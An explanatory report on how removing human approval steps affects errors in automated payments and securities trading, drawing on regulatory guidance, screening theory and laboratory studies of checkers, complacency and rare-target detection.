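# Effects of removing human approval steps on errors in automated transactions

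## What an approval step is, and how transactions came to run without one

An approval step makes a transaction wait until a person approves or rejects it. Banks, brokers and company finance departments have long used these steps to catch mistakes and fraud before money or securities move. Over the past half century they have removed many of them, mainly because human review is slow and expensive. A payment can now move between banks, or a share order can reach an exchange and trade, with only a computer approving it.

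The effect of removing an approval step on errors is not obvious. A second person catches some mistakes and misses others, while the replacement software may make fewer mistakes or may repeat the same one a thousand times in a minute. The remaining staff may watch less closely or take more risk once nobody has to sign off. The size of these effects depends on which step was removed and what replaced it.

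### A payment and a stock order, step by step

Suppose a company owes a supplier $5 million. A clerk in its finance department enters the amount and account number in the bank's online system. The payment waits there for a colleague's approval, which is the first point at which a person can stop it.

The second stop used to be inside the bank. When orders came on paper, by phone or by fax, a bank employee typed each one into the payment system, and a supervisor compared the entry with the order before releasing it. If the company's own entry goes directly into the bank's system, the supervisor has no retyping to check. Many banks still have a third stop, where software compares the names on the payment with sanctions lists and staff look at possible matches. According to an article from Global Law Experts, the usual safeguard is that no employee decides alone whether to clear or block a match.

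The bank then sends the payment over Fedwire, the US Federal Reserve's system for transfers between banks. The Fed debits the sending bank's account and credits the receiving bank's, which makes the transfer final. The company can then ask for its money back, but it cannot cancel the payment. Cross-border payments involve more parties. Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, found that on average 80% of the time a cross-border payment takes comes after it has left Swift's network, and it lists manual processes among the causes.

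In the days of paper, a pension fund that wanted 100,000 shares would phone a broker, where a sales trader wrote out a ticket and handed it to another trader to execute. Either trader could stop and ask whether the client meant it. Today the fund's software can pass the order to the broker's software, which sends it on to the exchange. Some firms still keep an approval step. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the European Union's markets regulator, mentions traders who must authorise orders, singly or in batches, before the orders go out.

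Once the exchange has matched the order with a seller, the rest is mostly bookkeeping. *The Lifecycle of a Trade* describes the steps. It comes from DTCC, the company that runs the main US clearing house for shares and the depository that holds them. The market's systems send the trade to the clearing house, which promises to complete it if either side fails. The clearing house works out what each firm owes on balance, the depository moves the shares, and the firms' banks move the money. Large investors have one more step, affirmation, in which the investor or its custodian agrees to the details the broker reported. A refusal to affirm can expose a mistake, but by then the broker has already bought the shares.

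An approval step can prevent an error only if it comes before a payment settles or a stock order is matched. A match can happen a fraction of a second after the order arrives.

### Four eyes

Under the four-eyes rule, the standard form of approval, one person prepares a transaction and another approves it. Open Risk Manual's *Four Eyes Principle* adds that the second person must be independent and competent. Kayhan (2024), a fraud-risk manager at Citigroup, uses the banking names for the two roles, "maker" and "checker".

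According to the Open Risk Manual, the rule is aimed mainly at mistakes in ordinary work and fraud by insiders. It helps somewhat against fraud even when the checker barely reads the entry, because a thief needs an accomplice or has to risk being noticed. To catch mistakes, the checker has to read the entry and have something to compare it with. A checker who sees only the finished payment can judge whether it seems plausible, but needs something like the invoice to tell whether it is right.

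### Five changes that go by one name

When a firm says that it has removed the human from a process, it may have done any of five things.

| What the firm does with the step | Does the transaction wait for a person? | What can still stop a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes it | No | Nothing at that point |
| Keeps it for exceptions only | Only if a rule singles it out | The checker, for those transactions |
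| Turns it into a soft warning | Until the user dismisses the alert | Usually the person who made the entry |
| Replaces it with an automatic check | No | A rule that someone wrote in advance |
| Moves it to after-the-fact review | No | Nothing, though a reviewer may reverse it or prevent the next |

Exceptions-only approval is common in payments. Swift describes threshold rules that move transactions, particularly high-value ones, from the automated flow into review queues. The checker then sees far fewer transactions, and the threshold determines which ones, so a mistaken payment of ordinary size never reaches the queue.

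A soft warning is an alert that the user can dismiss before continuing. No second person has to approve the transaction, but the person who made a mistake gets another chance to notice it. ESMA recommends that the alert take some effort to dismiss, such as retyping the order details, and that staff who monitor trading see it too.

A stricter kind of automatic check is the hard block, which refuses an order and which the user cannot override. ESMA does not count a check as a hard block if the trader or the trading desk can approve the order anyway, and it says a trader must not get round a block by splitting the order into smaller pieces. Changing the limit requires a review that involves the firm's risk and compliance staff. Firms sometimes move from warnings to refusals. In December 2025 DTCC began issuing warnings when clients of its trade-matching service left out the place of settlement,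 and it scheduled rejection of those trades for September 2026.

Most hard blocks in trading are pre-trade limits, which are automatic caps on the size, price or number of orders, applied before orders reach the market. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry's trade association, describes the cap on order size, called a "fat-finger" limit, and notes that the trader, the broker and the exchange may each set their own. EU rules make such limits compulsory for algorithmic trading. A limit checks every order in the same way, which a person can't be relied on to do. But it stops only the errors its designers anticipated. For example, a cap on size won't stop a normal-sized order for the wrong share.

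In after-the-fact review, people check transactions that have already gone through. According to the trade publication PostTrade 360, FIA recommends post-trade controls in addition to earlier ones, including reconciling a firm's records with reports of its executed trades. Such review is most useful when the firm can still reverse the transaction or when the same fault would otherwise keep recurring, but it comes too late to stop a single Fedwire payment to the wrong account.

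A kill switch, by contrast, stops all orders from a system at once. FIA says it typically blocks new orders and cancels those still waiting in the market, and that firms should use it as a last resort, when someone judges it necessary. A firm can therefore let transactions run without individual approval and still have a person in charge who can halt them all. The effectiveness of this control then depends on how quickly that person notices a problem.

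Real systems mix these approaches. A broker might remove the approval step for small orders, block very large ones automatically and send the rest to a trader. Comparisons of "human" and "automated" processing often compare two such mixtures, so readers need to know exactly what the automated side contained.

### Four kinds of error, and who could see them

A wrong entry occurs when someone types something other than what they intended, such as an extra zero, two swapped digits in an account number, or "buy" instead of "sell". People who defend approval steps usually have this kind of error in mind, and a checker looking at one transaction can often spot it. An extra zero stands out on a routine invoice, but swapped digits are hard to notice unless the checker compares them with the original.

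The person or program preparing a transaction can misread the instruction and then carry out that misreading correctly. Handwritten tickets made this easy to do. A client might ask for 100,000 shares, the trader might buy 10,000, and the contract might go out for 1,000. The ticket looks fine, so a checker can catch the error only by comparing it with the client's original words.

AI agents bring this kind of error back in a new form. An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to take actions, such as placing orders. Older trading programs take numbers as input, but an agent may take a sentence. "Move half of it out of tech" could mean half of the portfolio or half of the technology shares, and either reading produces a valid order.

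Bad judgement is harder to identify. The entry is correct and the instruction was read correctly, but the transaction is a poor idea, such as a loan to someone who will not repay or a bet too large for the fund that makes it. A checker can have all the available information and still not know whether the transaction is a mistake, because the outcome may not be clear for months. Two competent people may disagree about it. An approval step can stop some of these transactions, but it also stops some good ones.

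A person who reviews transactions one at a time can easily miss unintended ones produced by faulty software. ESMA discusses programs that split a large order into small "child orders". A loop in such a program can keep sending child orders until their total far exceeds the original order, even though each one is within every limit. ESMA therefore expects firms to cap the running total as well as each child order. A person approving child orders one by one would have to keep track of that total in their head. Some software faults are visible in a single order, such as an absurd price, but a price limit catches those faster than a person does.

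By this classification, approving transactions individually should work best against wrong entries, nearly as well against misread instructions if the checker has the original request, and least well against runaway software. This ranking covers only what a checker could notice, not how much checkers actually notice when most of the transactions they review are correct.

### How the manual steps went

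Payments became automated before trading did. In 1972 banks in California set up the first US automated clearing house, a system for exchanging payments electronically, because the volume of paper had become too much to handle. Trading followed over the next decades. FIA divides that change into three stages: shouting on exchange floors, "point and click" trading on screens in the 1990s, and automated trading systems in the 2000s. A witness told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that computers in the exchanges' data centres now do the work of specialists, the floor dealers who steadied prices by buying on dips and selling on rebounds.

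The paperwork after the trade took longer to automate. The industry calls this goal straight-through processing. The SEC (2023), the US securities regulator, uses the term for automating the whole process from execution to settlement "without manual intervention". London share dealers were working on it in the early 1990s. In the early systems, a missing field or a typing mistake in a message sent the transaction back to a person for repair, which is one of the tasks people still do.

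Shorter deadlines also pushed firms toward running transactions without an approval step. US share trades once had five business days to settle. The SEC adopted a rule in 1993 to cut this to three, another in 2017 to cut it to two, and a third in 2023 to cut it to one, which took effect in May 2024. Each cut left back offices less time to find and correct mistakes before settlement.

People now enter very little post-trade data by hand. DTCC's *Central Matching Service Provider (“CMSP”) Annual Report* covers trades by US institutional investors in 2025. Clients typed in fewer than 0.02% of allocations (the instructions that divide a large trade among several funds) and fewer than 0.15% of the confirmations that brokers submitted to the matching service. On 7 April 2025, during market turmoil, the service handled more than 3.7 million transactions, compared with a daily average of 1.9 million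 the year before. At ten seconds each, approving that day's transactions manually would have taken about 1,300 people a full eight-hour shift.

These figures count typing done after the trade, not approvals, and a portfolio manager may well have agreed to the trade before any of that typing began. There is no equally good figure for the trading stage. ESMA says that professional trading without computer algorithms is now the exception. But it counts an order as algorithmic if a computer set the price, timing or quantity, even if a trader then had to authorise it, so we can't tell from this how much trading runs without approval.

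### Why before-and-after error counts are rare

A natural way to study the effect of removing an approval step is to count errors for a year, remove the step, and count again. Hardly anyone has published such a study, partly because the approval step is also how the firm detects many of its errors. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 10,000 payments are wrong, the checker stops 70 of them, and complaints later reveal 40% of those that get through. With the checker, the firm records 82 errors, 70 from the checker and 12 from complaints. Without the checker, all 100 wrong payments go out and the firm records only the 40 that complaints reveal. Recorded errors fall by about half, while wrong payments sent rise from 30 to 100.

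Firms usually remove an approval step while also introducing new software, limits and deadlines, so any change in errors could come from any of these. They also automate clean, small, routine transactions first and leave the awkward ones to people, so the automated transactions would look better even if automation had no effect. In DTCC's report, for example, clients on its main automatic workflow had affirmed 99.55% of trades by nine in the evening on the day of the trade, compared with about 89% for clients who affirmed by hand. But the clients who automated probably had tidier data to begin with, and the figure measures how quickly trades were affirmed, not whether they were correct.

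The public data have the same gap. The SEC requires DTCC's matching service to report cancellations and the share of manual entries, neither of which is a count of errors. Cancelled confirmations generally stayed below 0.5% in 2025 but reached about 0.7% in April, which DTCC attributes to volatile markets. Firms keep records of their own mistakes but have little reason to publish them. The largest errors are also so rare that a single firm could go years before and after the change without one.

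Some systems never had a person approving individual transactions. Examples are high-frequency trading programs and automated market makers, which are blockchain programs that trade with anyone at a price set by a formula. Because these systems have no earlier version with human approval, they can only be compared with different systems in which a person approves transactions.

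## What theory predicts when a check is removed

A short calculation shows what a firm would need to know before dropping an approval step. Suppose that a share *p* of transactions is wrong. A checker catches a share *d* of the wrong ones (the catch rate), and each one that slips through costs the firm *L*. Checking a transaction costs *c*. The checker also stops a share *f* of the correct transactions by mistake, and each of these false rejections costs *b* in delay and extra work. The check pays for itself when

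p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·b

The left side is the average loss the checker prevents per transaction, and the right side is what the firm gives up to prevent it.

A hypothetical firm makes 10,000 payments a day. One payment in a thousand is wrong, and a missed error costs $5,000. Checking a payment costs $2. The checker rejects 0.5% of correct payments, and each of these rejections costs $100.

| Per day | Checker catches 60% | Checker catches 14% |
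|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments stopped | 6 | 1.4 |
| Losses prevented | $30,000 | $7,000 |
| Cost of checking | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost of false rejections | about $5,000 | about $5,000 |
| Net result | gain of about $5,000 | loss of about $18,000 |

The break-even catch rate is 50%. If the better checker became more cautious and stopped 1% of correct payments, these false rejections would cancel the whole gain.

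The same formula explains why many firms check only large payments. With the 60% checker, checking is worthwhile when a mistake would cost more than about $4,200. With the 14% checker, the threshold is nearly $18,000. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows a similar pattern in an environmental monitoring simulation in which a program passed some cases to a reviewer. Review cost slightly more than full automation when the cost of a missed case was low, but 78% less when a miss cost twenty times as much.

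The simulation also shows how a reviewer can add errors. The program alone was right 92.7% of the time. With a reviewer who was right 90% of the time, overall accuracy fell to 91.3%, because the reviewer's answer replaced the program's even when the program was correct. A payment checker can add errors this way only if they can change details such as account numbers, rather than just reject the payment.

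Few firms know their own *d* or *f*. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes separate counts of the machine errors that reviewers correct, the errors they accept, and the correct outputs they change for no reason. Counting the accepted errors requires an independent audit, since the reviewer didn't notice them.

### The one-in-a-million error

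Now suppose that one payment in a million contains an error that costs $50 million. The firm can expect one such error every 100 working days, at an average cost of $500,000 a day, ten times that of all its ordinary mistakes. If the checker who catches 14% of ordinary mistakes also catches 14% of these, the approval step prevents another $70,000 in losses a day, and its net effect changes from a loss of $18,000 a day to a gain of $52,000.

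A $50 million mistake every 100 days would ruin most firms, but the weak checker is still worth its cost when such mistakes are much rarer. The checker breaks even if one occurs in about every 3.9 million payments, or roughly every 390 working days.

This result may not hold, for two reasons. First, the share of disasters the checker catches may not be 14%. It could be much higher for a conspicuous error, such as a payment with three extra zeros, but a disaster caused by faulty software may look like ordinary business. Second, the value of a human check depends on which errors the automatic checks miss. A hard block on payment size might stop most of the disasters at almost no cost. If it stopped 90% of them, the weak checker would have only the remaining 10% left to catch, and the approval step would again lose about $11,000 a day.

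A clean record is weak evidence about errors this rare. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a study of how much checking AI-assisted work needs, uses the standard statistical rule that after *k* audited cases with no failure, one can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*k*. To show that disasters are rarer than one in 3.9 million, the firm would need almost 12 million clean payments, more than four years of business.

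### Screens in series

Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz set out a more general theory of approval chains in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), which compares two kinds of organisation. In a hierarchy, a proposal goes ahead only if every screener approves it. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, as when one bank turns down a borrower and another makes the loan. Hierarchies accept fewer bad proposals than polyarchies but reject more good ones.

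If two checkers must both approve a payment, each catches 60% of wrong payments, and their mistakes are independent, a wrong payment gets past both 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so the pair catches 84%. The pair also rejects about 1% of correct payments, twice as many as one checker would. A firm that removes an approval step should therefore expect to send more wrong payments and reject fewer correct ones.

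Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the cost of screening. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) added this cost to the theory in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* to work out the best number of screeners. In the example firm, the best number is one. The first checker leaves only four wrong payments a day for a second to find. The second would catch 2.4 of them, worth $12,000, at a cost of nearly $25,000. A firm with two such checkers could remove one and come out about $13,000 a day ahead, even though more errors would get through.

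In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) explains that if inspectors are independent, a second one raises a 70% detection rate to 91% and a third raises it to 97.3%, but warns that people who double-check each other are rarely independent. Two clerks in one office have usually had the same training and are looking at the same misleading invoice. The second signature adds cost but very little protection if both clerks miss the same errors.

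Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured how much AI checkers' errors overlap. They had 28 language models approve or reject items in four tasks, such as checking facts and reviewing code, and estimated the correlation between their errors on a scale where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means they fall on the same items. For repeated runs of one model, the median was 1.00, and a majority vote among three runs was hardly better than a single run. For openly available models from different families, the average was about 0.6. A firm that runs the same AI approver twice therefore has, in effect, one approver. If people make different mistakes from AI models, a person may catch more of what the first model missed than a second model would, even if the person is a worse checker overall, but Li and Hai did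 not test people.

### When the checker changes the preparer

The calculations so far hold *p* constant, but people may take less care when they know a checker will look at their work. Suppose preparers get 0.1% of payments wrong when nobody checks them and 0.2% when somebody does, and the checker catches 40% of the errors. Then 0.12% of payments go out wrong with the checker, compared with 0.1% without one.

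The check would cost the firm a net $35,000 a day, because without it the preparers would have made only ten errors a day. This loss would not be visible in the firm's own records. The checker's log would list eight errors stopped each day, worth $40,000, against checking costs of about $25,000, so the check would appear to save $15,000 a day.

If preparers take less care because they know someone will check their work, their extra errors can cancel out the benefit of the check. Their error rate would have to rise by two-thirds to offset a checker who catches 40% of errors, but only by about a sixth to offset one who catches 14%.

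In laboratory experiments, it is mostly the second person who eases off. Cymek had people search simulated X-ray images for a hidden letter, either alone or as one of two successive inspectors. When the second inspector could see the first one's marks, first inspectors spent 8.9 seconds on each image and second inspectors spent 7.0, compared with 7.6 for people working alone. The difference between first inspectors and people working alone narrowly missed statistical significance. The pairs still found more targets than people working alone. Each group had about 20 people, and searching for letters is not much like entering payments, but the result does not support the idea that a first person eases off because a second one follows.

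Sharing a task can hurt performance more when nobody can tell who did what. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, an experiment on people watching an automated system, those who shared the task found 25% fewer failures than those who worked alone, and the team as a whole did no better than one person. This drop in performance disappeared when people expected feedback on their individual work.

Evidence from bank lending on how approval affects preparers is mixed. Brown, Schaller and colleagues, in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, studied 10,568 credit ratings at six banks and found that loan officers proposed inflated ratings when a colleague had to approve them. The approvers expected this and reversed part of the inflation. Experienced officers then inflated the parts of the rating that approvers were least likely to correct. The approvers therefore spent some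 of their effort correcting inflation that the approval requirement had caused.

Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, found the opposite at a multinational bank in Argentina. The bank's policy was to assign each business client a new loan officer after about three years. Officers tended to play down bad news about their clients because it reflected badly on the officers themselves. The paper compared default rates by risk rating, adjusting for other banks' ratings of the same firms. At the end of the second year, clients rated 2 defaulted no more often than clients with the safest rating, 1. At the end of the third year, when a new officer was about to take over, the difference in default rates was 28 percentage points.

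Officers became more candid even about clients who ended up staying with them, so the prospect of review was enough to change what they reported. Ratings that a computer calculated from the clients' accounts showed no such change. The officers had good reason to worry about review, because bad news that a successor exposed did two to four times as much damage to an officer's career as bad news the officer had reported.

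If expecting a review reduces errors in payments, even a poor checker can be worth keeping. Suppose the error rate is 0.1% when review is expected and would double otherwise. Removing the checker who catches 14% of errors would then cost the example firm about $32,000 a day, even though that checker stops only one or two errors a day.

The most likely explanation for the difference between the two lending studies is who takes the blame. An approver who quietly adjusts a rating does the officer little harm, but the officer is blamed for an error that a successor discovers. If this guess from two studies of lending is right, much of a check's benefit doesn't depend on delaying the transaction, and after-the-fact review that traces mistakes to the person who made them could keep preparers careful once the approval step is removed.

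### Risk compensation

Risk compensation, the idea that people relax when something protects them, has a long history in road safety. In the 1960s, the US government began to require seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and other safety features in cars (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that drivers responded by taking more risks. He estimated that the rules saved no lives overall, because additional deaths among people outside the cars offset the lives saved inside them.

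Risk compensation theory predicts that preparers will double-check their own work once nobody else does, so removing an approval step would be less harmful than it looks. It also predicts that traders will take bigger positions when they have an automatic loss limit.

The main objection is to the size of the effect. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited several studies in which seat belts and safer car designs substantially reduced occupant deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the direct benefit of the safety devices far outweighed it. A review of driver behaviour from Science Serving Society found that responses to safety changes vary so widely that the term "risk compensation" is misleading, because it suggests a narrower range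 of reactions than the studies show.

Partial offset is therefore a better starting assumption than full offset. There is also reason to expect less offset in a payments office than on the road, because a careless driver may get hurt, while a careless clerk mostly risks the employer's money and so has less reason to make up for a missing checker. Errors could be higher with a checker than without one, but nobody should assume this without measuring it.

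### The people who remain

Software that takes over routine transactions leaves people to watch it and handle what it can't. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which draws mostly on industrial plants, is the classic account of why this is harder than it sounds. Designers automate because they consider the operator unreliable, but they leave the operator all the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator loses skill through lack of practice and then needs more skill than usual when something breaks.

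Operators also lose track of what the system is doing. Those who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, which someone called in by an alarm can't do. Similarly, a bank clerk who sees only the payments that software has flagged would gradually forget what a normal payment to a given supplier looks like.

Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. When a computer decides faster than a person and uses more information, the person monitoring it can't verify each decision as it happens, and can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. If the firm installed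 the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why that person's judgement should override the computer's.

The paper is a short argument with little data on errors. The experiments it cites had mixed results. In one pair of tests, people controlled a simple system better by hand, but in a busy cockpit simulator they did better with the autopilot. The paper also does not show that automation increases errors overall. If software cut the example firm's error rate from 0.1% to 0.01%, one wrong payment a day would go out with nobody checking, compared with four under the old process, where the checker caught 60% of errors. Bainbridge's case is strongest for rare failures that a person has to take over and fix, and one of those may cost more than years of small mistakes.

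A checker can have a low catch rate without being complacent. In Lijo's model, a person checking a machine's draft keeps looking until another minute of searching is likely to save less than a minute of later work. If an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten minutes to fix, and 600 minutes to clean up if nobody finds it, the person should stop once the chance that an error remains has fallen to 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

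A sensible checker stops once the share of drafts that are still wrong falls to 0.85%, however good the machine is. If 8.5% of drafts are wrong to begin with, the checker catches 90% of the errors. If 1.7% are wrong, the checker catches half, and below 0.85% it makes sense not to check at all. Until the machine reaches that level, improving it makes the work faster but no more accurate, because the person checks less. A firm that removes the approval step once its software has become very reliable may be removing a check that people had already almost stopped doing.

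Checkers become complacent when they overrate the machine. With a fairly error-prone machine, someone who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes per task but leaves the organisation 33.5 minutes worse off overall, once the missed errors are counted. Someone who overestimates the error rate by the same factor wastes only about seven minutes. Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer checking briefs drawn from company filings. When he told it that the drafts contained a tenth of their actual number of errors, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

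### One fault, thousands of errors

Clerks mostly make mistakes one at a time, but a software fault repeats the same error on every transaction that meets the same condition. Suppose the example firm's payments are all correct on 999 days out of 1,000, and on the remaining day a fault makes all 10,000 wrong. The average error rate is still 0.1% and the average loss is still $50,000 a day, but the firm now loses $50 million in one day.

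If the 14% checker has a separate 14% chance of noticing each bad payment, about six will get through before the checker notices one. If somebody then stops the program, the firm loses roughly $30,000 instead of $50 million, and the approval step now gains about $25,000 a day on average. But the wrong payments may all look equally plausible, so a checker who approves one approves them all. In that case the checker has a 14% chance of preventing the disaster and an 86% chance of approving all 10,000 payments, and the step loses an average of $18,000 a day, as before.

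When a faulty program keeps sending bad orders, the loss is roughly the rate of trading, times the average loss per trade, times the time it takes to stop the program. A program that sends 50 bad orders a second, each losing $20, loses $1,000 a second. An automatic limit that halts it after five seconds keeps the loss to $5,000. If people take 20 minutes to notice and agree on what to do, the loss is $1.2 million. The US broker Knight Capital lost hundreds of millions of dollars to a runaway program in 2012.

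An approval step limits how fast bad orders go out, even when the checker notices nothing. A person who spends ten seconds on each order and approves every one would release 120 bad orders in those 20 minutes, for a loss of $2,400. Removing the step removes this delay as well as the checker's judgement, so the replacement has to work as fast as the trading. Bainbridge thought that people could handle a shutdown if the process could safely run for several minutes while they worked out what was wrong. She argued that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

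Stopping the program also doesn't reverse trades that have already gone through. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that kill switches and rollbacks may not work well on AI agents, particularly those that take irreversible actions. Payments are irreversible once they settle, so the size of the loss depends on how many go out before anyone reacts.

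## Laboratory experiments on people who check machines

Laboratory experiments can measure how many errors a checker misses, which most banks and brokers cannot do. A researcher plants a known number of faults in a task, asks people to find them, and counts the ones they miss. But the tasks were very different from financial work. Most participants were students who spent about an hour searching for letters in blurry pictures or monitoring a simulated chemical plant, and they lost little or nothing when they missed a fault. A clerk might do better because their job is at stake, or worse after years of approving invoices. Differences between groups within one experiment are therefore more likely to hold in a payments office than the exact percentage of faults missed.

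### Watching a machine that seldom changes

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its real error rate warrants. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence of its effect on performance. Forty people operated a flight simulator on a desktop computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which people had to notice themselves. The share it caught was constant for some people, either high or low, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

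After about 20 minutes, people monitoring an automated routine with constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability kept changing. Some of the constant routines were consistently poor, so the 
quality of the machine can't be the whole explanation. Predictability alone may have made people pay less attention. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently whether the routine's reliability was constant or changing.

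A manager who approves payments between meetings is much like someone who has to steer and manage fuel at the same time, while a full-time reviewer is closer to someone who only monitors. For full-time reviewers, this result is more encouraging than the experiments Bainbridge cited, but each session lasted only half an hour, about as long as people in those experiments could stay attentive.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice doesn't overcome this. The review also covers automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice when it is wrong. A clerk might pass a fraudulent payment because the screening software raised no alarm, or reject a legitimate one because the software flagged it. According to the review, this bias affects both individuals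 and teams, and training and instructions do not prevent it.

Someone with three tasks may sensibly give the least attention to the one that a machine does well, so missed failures alone don't prove complacency. To call people complacent, a researcher needs to know how much checking the machine's true error rate justified. The error gets through either way, but better information about the error rate might help a complacent checker, while someone who already checks as much as is justified needs a way to check that takes less time or effort.

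### Errors that rarely come up

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, studied it because of screening tasks such as looking for knives in luggage or tumours in mammograms. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people in their study missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Other researchers have since found the effect with road hazards, baggage scans and medical images. Training doesn't remove it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport screeners.

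The miss rate can be much higher than 30%. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of trials of a security-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the very rare items may also have been harder to recognise, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

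Mitroff thinks searchers respond to how often each particular item turns up, not just to how often they find anything. If so, a payments clerk could be good at spotting mistakes that come up every week but still miss one that might come up once in several years, such as a changed bank account on a familiar supplier's invoice.

In the example firm, one payment in a thousand is wrong, so its errors would fall in the game's rarest group. If the firm's checker also caught 27% of them, the firm would lose about $11,500 a day on the approval step. A game can't establish the catch rate in a payment office, but the checker must catch half of the errors for the step to break even, and the evidence on rare targets gives little reason to assume the checker would.

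Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People could still tell targets from harmless items about as well, but they wanted much more evidence before reporting a target, so they missed more targets and typically raised fewer false alarms. The true shift may be smaller than the estimate, because the largest shifts came from small studies, which is a common sign that journals have favored striking results. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible results came with usable data, and few experiments used targets rarer than 1%.

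A higher threshold can benefit the firm. Suppose wrong payments look three standard deviations more suspicious than correct ones on average, and suspicion follows a bell curve for both. The table applies the two miss rates from Wolfe and colleagues to 10,000 payments in a day, ten of them wrong.

| Per day | Lower threshold (7% missed) | Higher threshold (30% missed) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments stopped | 9.3 | 7 |
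| Correct payments stopped | about 640 | about 66 |
| Losses prevented | $46,500 | $35,000 |
| Cost of false rejections | about $64,000 | about $6,600 |
| Result before the cost of checking | loss of about $17,000 | gain of about $28,000 |

The checker who misses more errors is worth far more to this firm until a missed error costs about $25,000. People may set their threshold by how often errors occur, when it should also depend on how much the errors cost. A clerk whose threshold suits $5,000 errors will be too lax about a $50 million one.

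Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the prevalence effect, people's tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare, mainly to inattention. They had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with a T present on either 10% or 50% of trials. After a quarter of the trials, they asked people whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect. This may not contradict the threshold account, because someone who answers "nothing there" while their mind is wandering can produce the same statistical pattern as someone who demands more evidence. The finding comes from one online experiment and relies on self-reports, although the researchers withheld feedback so that people would not report mind wandering just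 because they had been told of a mistake.

Some misses are slips that people can correct. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people answer faster when targets are rare, and that they miss far fewer targets when they can correct their last answer. The equivalent for payments would be to hold each one for a minute after approval so that the approver can recall it. That would be easy to try, although *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the tendency to miss rare targets as stubborn and most attempts to reduce it as disappointing.

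Airports insert fake images of weapons into the X-ray stream so that screeners see threats more often. A firm could similarly plant fake wrong payments in the approval queue, as long as a later step removed any that the checker approved. This would probably increase false rejections, but it would also let the firm measure how often its checkers catch errors, at least of the kinds it planted.

### A second person watching

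Many firms respond to weak checking by adding another checker. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), tested this with 36 people, all but one students, who ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. One of their three tasks was to check an automatic controller by opening the raw readings behind each of its 144 decisions. People working alone fully checked an average of 112 decisions, compared with 85 for people who believed that a partner was checking the same decisions.

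Each pair covered 125 decisions between them, not significantly more in statistical terms than the 112 covered by one person working alone. If two people had each kept up the solo rate and chosen independently which decisions to check, they would have covered about 137. Sharing the task lost about half of the expected gain, and perhaps all of it. People with a partner checked slightly less over time, while people working alone checked slightly more.

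The controller never made a mistake in those 48 minutes, so the skipped checks did no harm. The follow-up, *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, included failures, and pairs did better than people working alone only when they expected individual feedback.

Adding people doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Scott Sagan, who studies the safety of hazardous technologies. He found that if each added person makes everyone about 15% less reliable, a crew of two or three still does better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse. Banks have sent large payments by mistake after several people approved them.

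The partners in these experiments worked at the same time. Payments usually go to one person and then another, and in that arrangement it matters a lot whether the second person can see the first person's work. Cymek describes two experiments in a simulated chemical plant in which a second person checked product quality after a first. When second checkers could see the verdicts of a reliable partner, they checked much less and found fewer defects. When they couldn't see the verdicts, they worked as hard as people working alone. First checkers did not ease off in either case. Pairs found more defects than individuals in both experiments, so even a less thorough second check helped.

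Cymek also ran a version of the X-ray search in which neither inspector saw the other's work. Those pairs found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for people working alone, and slightly more than the 65% expected from two people working independently. They also raised more false alarms, averaging 3.0 per 320 images instead of 1.6.

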